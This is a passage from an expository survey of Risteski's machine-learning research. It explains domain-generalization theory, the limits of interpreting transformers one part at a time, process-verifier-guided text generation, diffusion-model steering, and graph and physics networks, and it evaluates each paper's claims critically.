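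- The feature space has more dimensions than that invariant part.
- The density of the outcome, given the invariant part, is continuous. (For classification, the condition is instead that more than one label is always possible.)

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems. In the two-environment example, the relation between the projection and the label is invariant in training but changes at test time, so the first condition fails. Toyota and Fukumizu left open how to guarantee that condition outside simple linear models. They also assumed that one can solve the constrained problem exactly, whereas the non-linear construction takes advantage of the penalty used to approximate the constraint.

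### Domain generalization as a game

A worst-case analysis of one test environment can be too pessimistic, since nature doesn't usually choose environments to do harm. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, published at AISTATS 2022, replaced it with a game of many rounds. In round t, the player picks parameters β_t. An adversary then mixes the E environments with weights λ_t that add up to one, and the player's loss f_t(β_t) is the weighted sum of the losses in the environments. After T rounds, the player's regret is

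R_T = Σₜ f_t(β_t) − min_β Σₜ f_t(β),

the extra loss compared with the best fixed parameters in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra loss per round goes to zero.

Interpolation means that the weights cannot be negative, so each test distribution is a mixture of the original ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that when the loss in each environment is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl), the adversary can force regret of order log T. Ordinary ERM, refitted after each round to everything seen so far, achieves this rate. ERM is therefore minimax-optimal in this setting, meaning that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate, even one that knows all the environments in advance.

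For extrapolation, the adversary may use weights as low as −α. Subtracting one convex function from another can produce a non-convex function with many local minima, which makes the player's problem much harder. If the adversary can react to each move, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. If it must fix its sequence in advance, the best possible regret is of order √T. A noisy version of ERM achieves this rate, but it relies on a subroutine for the hard step of minimizing non-convex functions.

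Achieving slow-growing regret is NP-hard in that second case. The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network in which no two points are connected. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed two convex losses whose weighted difference has a minimum of one divided by the size of that set. A polynomial-time player with slow-growing regret could therefore find the size to within a factor of two, which is impossible unless P = NP.

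The paper describes extrapolation as "exponentially more difficult" than interpolation, which is more than the theorem proves. P ≠ NP rules out polynomial running times but not times between polynomial and exponential. The NP-hardness proof does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about running times.

The practical meaning of this result is less certain. A mixture with negative weights may not be a probability distribution, so some of the adversary's moves may correspond to no possible test data. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledged this and left open how best to model extrapolation. The result also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

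### Iterative feature matching

The requirement of more than d environments is a fact about particular methods and a particular model. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper with Risteski as a co-author, asked whether another algorithm could manage with fewer. They kept the linear model but let the covariance of the environmental features vary. In each environment it is an arbitrary bounded matrix plus an independent random one. The algorithm works in rounds:

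1. Divide the training environments into small groups and start with all the features.
2. Using the first group, find the largest set of directions on which the features, given the label, have the same covariance in every environment of the group. Discard the rest.
3. Repeat with the remaining directions and a new group, until the number of directions equals the number of invariant features, which the user must know in advance.
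4. Train an ordinary classifier on what is left.

The algorithm keeps the invariant features in every round because their covariance is the same in every environment. It keeps environmental directions only if their covariances happen to match across the environments in that round. Choosing k directions among d environmental features means choosing about kd numbers, while each environment imposes about k² equations, so roughly d/k environments rule out a match on k environmental directions. When k is half of d, this number is small and hardly depends on d, so a small group of environments is enough to halve the environmental directions. The next group halves them again, and after about log₂ d rounds none are left. Each round needs new environments because the algorithm fitted the remaining directions to the old ones, and the random covariances of a new group are independent of that choice.

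With 1,000 environmental features, this takes about ten rounds, whereas IRM needs 1,001 environments. The total is of order log d only if one ignores the group size, which also grows logarithmically. Chen and colleagues proved that ERM and IRM can still fail with d or fewer environments under the new assumption, so the improvement comes from the algorithm and not just from easier data.

The random covariances are essential, because matching covariances in the earlier example with unit variances would keep the misleading projection. Chen and colleagues noted that a simpler algorithm needs only a constant number of environments under their assumption, though it is too brittle to use when the assumption doesn't hold. In simulations with 3 invariant and 32 environmental features, their method had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. The full algorithm was unsuitable for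 handwritten digits with an added row of misleading noise, because matching without labels would not find features that identify the digit, so they tested the idea within an existing method, CORAL. Matching features at several layers of a network worked better than matching only at the last one, provided the layers got narrower.

### Retraining the last layer

IRM and its successors change how the whole network learns, on the assumption that ERM learns the wrong features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested that assumption in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM on the training domains and then froze everything except the last linear layer. They retrained this layer on images from the training and test domains together, then evaluated the network on other images from the test domain. This would not be a legitimate training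 method, since the test domain is supposed to be unseen, but it measures how much useful information the frozen features contain.

Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points over the best methods of the time. It usually came close to that of a network trained end to end on all the domains, though a gap of about five points remained on a few. The same method worked poorly on features from before the fine-tuning, so the large number of features alone did not explain the gain. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that ERM may already learn good enough features and that the main difficulty is finding a robust linear classifier without seeing the test domain.

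Their method for this, DARE, treats each domain as a distorted version of a common space and tries to undo the distortion. It whitens the features x of domain e by multiplying them by Σₑ^(−1/2), where Σₑ is their covariance, so that they have unit variance and no correlation with each other. It then solves

minimize Σₑ E_e[ℓ(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)x, y)], subject to softmax(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)μₑ) = (1/k, …, 1/k) for every e,

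where k is the number of classes and μₑ the average feature vector. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so the constraint makes the average example of each domain equally likely to belong to every class. A shift in the average then has no effect on predictions, which matters because nobody knows the test domain's average in advance. Its covariance is unknown too, so DARE uses the mean of the training domains' whitening matrices. IRM would discard a feature whose scale varies between domains, whereas DARE rescales it and keeps it.

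Rosenfeld and colleagues compared linear classifiers on the same frozen features in 18 test domains from four benchmarks. DARE had a higher average accuracy than ERM in 15 of them. The gains were about three points in each domain of Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects, and mostly smaller elsewhere. On domain L of VLCS, which combines four older photograph collections, DARE scored 62.5% and ERM 66.1%. This was the second-largest difference in either direction, after a 4.1-point gain on one domain of DomainNet. The paper's claim that DARE consistently matches or beats earlier methods is therefore a little too strong. DARE also recovers only part of the improvement that the cheating experiment showed was possible.

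IRM also beat ERM in many of these comparisons, including on most of DomainNet. But IRM's accuracy tended to fall as the weight on its penalty increased. ERM also did about as well as IRM once Rosenfeld and colleagues reduced each domain's weight in proportion to its size, which kept large domains from dominating. Most of IRM's advantage therefore probably came from reweighting the domains rather than from invariance.

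Later work supports retraining the last layer but has complicated the explanation of why it works. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examined one possible explanation, neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. If collapse caused the last layer's bias, it should appear during ordinary training. The paper found little collapse on two image and two text benchmarks, and the features varied about as much on training data as on held-out data.

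*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that retraining the last layer is sometimes not enough, and that features from the middle of a network are less sensitive to distribution shift than those just before the output. This counts against the idea that the final features are always sufficient, but it is consistent with the broader claim that ERM learns useful features. A network may compute the right features but lose some of them in its later layers, and a linear classifier on top cannot recover them.

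## Language models and neural equation solvers

Retraining the last layer uses the rest of the network as a fixed source of features, regardless of how it computes them. Interpretability researchers study that computation, often by examining one part of a trained network at a time. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues, including Risteski, used a very simple task to find out when this approach misleads.

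### Reading a transformer one part at a time

The task is to predict the next symbol in a string from a Dyck language, the set of strings in which all brackets match. With round and square brackets, [()] belongs to the language and ([)] does not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and Wen and colleagues set a maximum depth. To predict which type of closing bracket can come next, a program only has to know the type of the last bracket still open. The textbook method uses a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears.

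Each attention layer of a transformer computes, at every position, a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The table of weights is called the attention pattern. Earlier researchers had found patterns that put most of the weight on the last open bracket, which looks like the behavior of a stack, although a transformer doesn't have one.

Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task without such a pattern. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. For such a network to predict optimally at every length, the contributions of the two brackets in each matched pair must cancel out in the second layer's sum. Inserting the same matched pair into a string many times doesn't change the correct prediction, but any non-zero total from the pair would eventually outweigh the information about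 which bracket is still open.

Many attention patterns meet this condition, including a uniform one. Suppose a round bracket at depth 1 contributes a vector u when it opens and −u when it closes, and a square bracket at depth 2 contributes v and −v. After the string ([] the sum is u + v − v = u, so the round bracket is the one still open. Because the attention weights are the same everywhere, they contain no information about the brackets. Networks with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy in practice.

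A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues proved that a large enough transformer with random weights can almost certainly be turned into a close approximation of any given smaller one by setting some of its weights to zero. After this pruning, some layers only pass their input along, and these layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any one matrix, there are two pruned networks that share that matrix but compute different functions.

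These proofs show that uninformative solutions exist but leave open whether training finds them, so Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns were mostly not stack-like and varied with the random starting weights. The average squared difference between the patterns of two runs was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 in one setting with a fixed first layer, so a tightly constrained design can produce consistent patterns.

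The networks had one attention head per layer and the language was artificial, whereas real language models have many heads per layer and far richer data. The title also sounds broader than the result. Wen and colleagues accepted that interpretable patterns can emerge, and said their findings do not contradict mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a network work together. But a researcher who finds a stack-like head still needs separate evidence that the network relies on it.

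### Generating text with a process verifier

A process verifier scores a language model's partial answer by its chance of being completed correctly. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, ICML 2025), a paper from Risteski's group, studies how many calls to the language model such a verifier can save. Its theory assumes a perfect verifier that outputs yes if some correct completion exists and no otherwise.

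Suppose the only acceptable answer is a string of D zeros and the model picks each digit, 0 or 1, at random. Generating whole strings until one is right takes D·2ᴰ calls on average, or about 21 million for D = 20. If the verifier checks every digit, each position takes two attempts on average, or 40 calls in total for the same D.

In other cases the verifier makes an NP-hard problem easy. For example, the task may be to write a string of zeros and ones that selects numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. Checking a finished string is simple, but finding one is NP-hard. A perfect verifier makes it possible to find one with a few calls per digit. However, that verifier must itself solve an NP-hard problem, since its answer on the empty string reveals whether a solution exists.

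Botta and colleagues also constructed a model that produces an acceptable ending only after one secret string of D − 1 digits. They say that finding the string takes at least 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls in expectation. The correct figure is about half that, because a search in random order finds the string halfway through on average, but it is still exponential in D. A process verifier as they define it would not help, because the constraint is that the digits have an even sum, and every unfinished string can still meet it.

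Even a perfect verifier can distort the probabilities of correct answers. Suppose a three-digit binary answer must contain at least one zero. Seven strings qualify, and under a uniform model they should be equally likely. But a program that checks each digit as it writes produces 110 a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth of the time, because after 11 it has to write 0. This is a problem for someone who wants a representative sample rather than a single valid proof.

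For practical use, Botta and colleagues trained a verifier and let the program backtrack up to Q times. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the program erases the last B tokens (words or pieces of words), fills those positions with the model's most probable tokens, and continues. Erasing several tokens helps because the mistake often comes from an unusual passage slightly earlier.

They tested this on a small transformer trained on bracket strings. On prompts the model had tended to fail, accuracy rose from 33% to 92% with Q = 4 and B = 6. On 10,000 new prompts with an unusual mix of brackets, errors fell from 462 to 200 with Q = B = 4. When the model already used nucleus sampling, a common method that excludes unlikely tokens, errors fell by less, from 240 to 179.

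The more realistic test used CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model for programming, to write test cases for a simple Python function. With backtracking, 71.4% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best standard sampling. The standard errors over five runs were 1.1 and 4.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With a rule-based verifier that made no mistakes, the figure was still only 71.9%, which suggests that the language model was the bottleneck.

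### When the verifier makes mistakes

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), an ICLR 2026 paper that Risteski co-authored, studies verifiers that give a numerical score with some error. It lists an OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grant among Risteski's sources of funding.

Let p be the language model's probabilities, and let V(y) be the chance that the model will complete the partial answer y correctly. If a program picks each next token t with probability proportional to p(t | y)·V(yt), its answers follow exactly the model's distribution restricted to correct answers. If a verifier only approximates V, small errors can compound. Suppose answers contain only the letters a and b, and the verifier's score is 5% too high whenever the last letter is a. A string of 100 a's should be as likely as a string of 100 b's, but it becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as likely.

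That is the most extreme comparison. A typical answer contains 51.2 a's instead of 50, which is hard to notice. But the distortion grows with length, and in an answer of 10,000 letters, the average number of a's rises from 5,000 to 5,122, about 2.4 standard deviations.

Rohatgi and colleagues reduced this problem with a random walk that can go backwards. From an unfinished answer y, the program chooses between two kinds of move:

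- Add a token a, with weight p(a | y)·V(ya).
- Erase the last token, with weight V(y).

If the verifier scores an unfinished answer twice as high as it should, the weight on moving to that answer doubles, but so does the weight on backing out of it. The link between y and ya has weight p(ya)·V(ya). The walk uses each link equally often in both directions, and its long-run probability of being at any answer is proportional to the total weight of that answer's links. A finished answer has only one link, so its probability is proportional to p(y)·V(y). If the program can check finished answers exactly, this is the desired distribution, even if the verifier scored unfinished answers incorrectly.

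The verifier's errors affect the walk's mixing time. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors, when answers have H tokens and the verifier's scores are within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. After those steps, the walk may be at an unfinished answer, so the program may have to repeat it about H times. A known modification reduces the total from order H³ to order H², which is still many more than the H steps needed to generate text without backtracking.

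A trained verifier is unlikely to be accurate on every text. Rohatgi and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, that if the verifier's errors are small on average over the desired answers, the walk gives most of those answers a reasonable share of the probability. However, training usually controls the average error on texts the language model generates, and they proved that this is not enough. Good answers may be so rare among those texts that the verifier never learns to score them, which is another case of distribution shift.

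In one experiment, they trained a transformer on bracket strings that were mostly square, then asked it to complete a string of 16 round ones. They drew 3,000 completions with each method:

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Verifier without backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Random walk with backtracking | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
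| The same walk with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |

Picking the best of eight candidates was the most accurate of these methods but produced few different answers. The random walk was nearly as accurate and gave much more varied answers. Adding momentum makes the walk wander less, which eliminates most of the steps. But in another bracket test, the basic walk matched the desired distribution better than sampling without backtracking, and the version with momentum did not.

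The gains were less clear on Python test cases. The walk came closer to the correct distribution of test-case lengths, with an error of 70 instead of 92, but did about as well as sampling without backtracking on two other measures. All these experiments stopped at the first finished answer, a shortcut that the theorems do not cover.

### Steering diffusion models

The same problem arises for images. Steering a diffusion model with a reward r means drawing x with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(r(x)), where p is the model's original distribution.

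For a linear reward r(x) = v·x, *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* gives an exact formula. A diffusion model provides the score s_σ(x) at each noise level σ. The score of the steered distribution is

v/√(1 − σ²) + s_σ(x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²)).

So the program evaluates the original model at a shifted point and adds a constant vector. It needs no retraining.

An upward-curving reward such as ½(v·x)² reduces to the linear case, because exp(t²/2) is the average of exp(zt) over a standard Gaussian z. The algorithm draws z from a suitable distribution and then steers with the linear reward z(v·x). It runs in polynomial time if the reward curves in only a few directions and its coefficients are not too large.

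The hardness proof for downward-curving rewards uses the partition problem, which is to give each of the whole numbers a₁, …, a_d a plus or minus sign so that they add up to zero. For 3, 1 and 2, one solution is 3 − 1 − 2. In the proof, p generates all the signs at random, and the reward is a large negative multiple of the squared sum. If a solution exists, the steered model outputs a solution more than 99% of the time, so a fast and accurate steering method would quickly solve an NP-hard problem. But the hard cases may need exponentially large numbers, so the theorem does not rule out a method whose running time grows with the size of the reward's coefficients. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi think that such a method is unlikely to exist.

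### Neural networks for scientific problems

Small changes to a network's design, such as connections that skip layers, have often had large effects in deep learning. Risteski's November 2025 talk at Columbia University covered three such changes for scientific problems.

The first concerns graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are links. Usually each node stores a vector and updates it in every layer using its neighbours' vectors. Rohatgi, Marwah and colleagues (2024), in *Towards characterizing the value of edge embeddings in Graph Neural Networks*, compared this design with one that stores a vector on every link. They constructed a graph with about n nodes on which the link version can find the most probable state of a model like the Ising models above in a constant number of layers. If each vector holds only a fixed number of bits,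 the node version needs at least on the order of √n layers for the same task.

The proof tracks how much information can pass through the nodes, which each have little memory. Without the memory limit, the node version can simulate the link version with one extra layer. This is why the older theory, which classifies graph networks by the symmetries they respect and ignores memory, does not distinguish the two versions.

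In experiments on popular benchmarks, networks with link vectors did at least as well as otherwise identical networks without them. They did significantly better on star-shaped graphs, where all information passes through one central hub. These results fit Risteski's claim that current benchmarks would not have suggested adding link vectors. However, the labels in the star-graph test came from a random network with link vectors, so the test favoured that design.

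The second change adds memory to networks that predict how a physical system changes over time. Risteski based it on Mori–Zwanzig theory, which describes how the visible part of a system evolves when the rest is hidden. For example, the current position of a frictionless pendulum making small swings does not determine its future, because the pendulum could be moving either way. Position and velocity together do, and so do two successive positions: in suitable units, with time step h, x(t + h) = 2cos(h)·x(t) − x(t − h). The earlier position makes up for the missing velocity, which is why memory helped mainly when the network received only part of the system's state. Risteski provided this memory with state-space models, network layers that keep a running summary of earlier inputs.

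The third change is for steady-state equations, whose solutions do not change over time, such as the temperature of a metal plate whose edges are held at fixed temperatures. A common way to solve them is to start from a guess and correct it until further corrections make no difference. An ordinary network can imitate this process with one layer for each correction. A deep equilibrium model instead uses one layer f and solves for an output z that the layer leaves unchanged, z = f(z, x), where x describes the problem. It can therefore make as many corrections as necessary without extra parameters. Risteski reported that this improved both efficiency and robustness.
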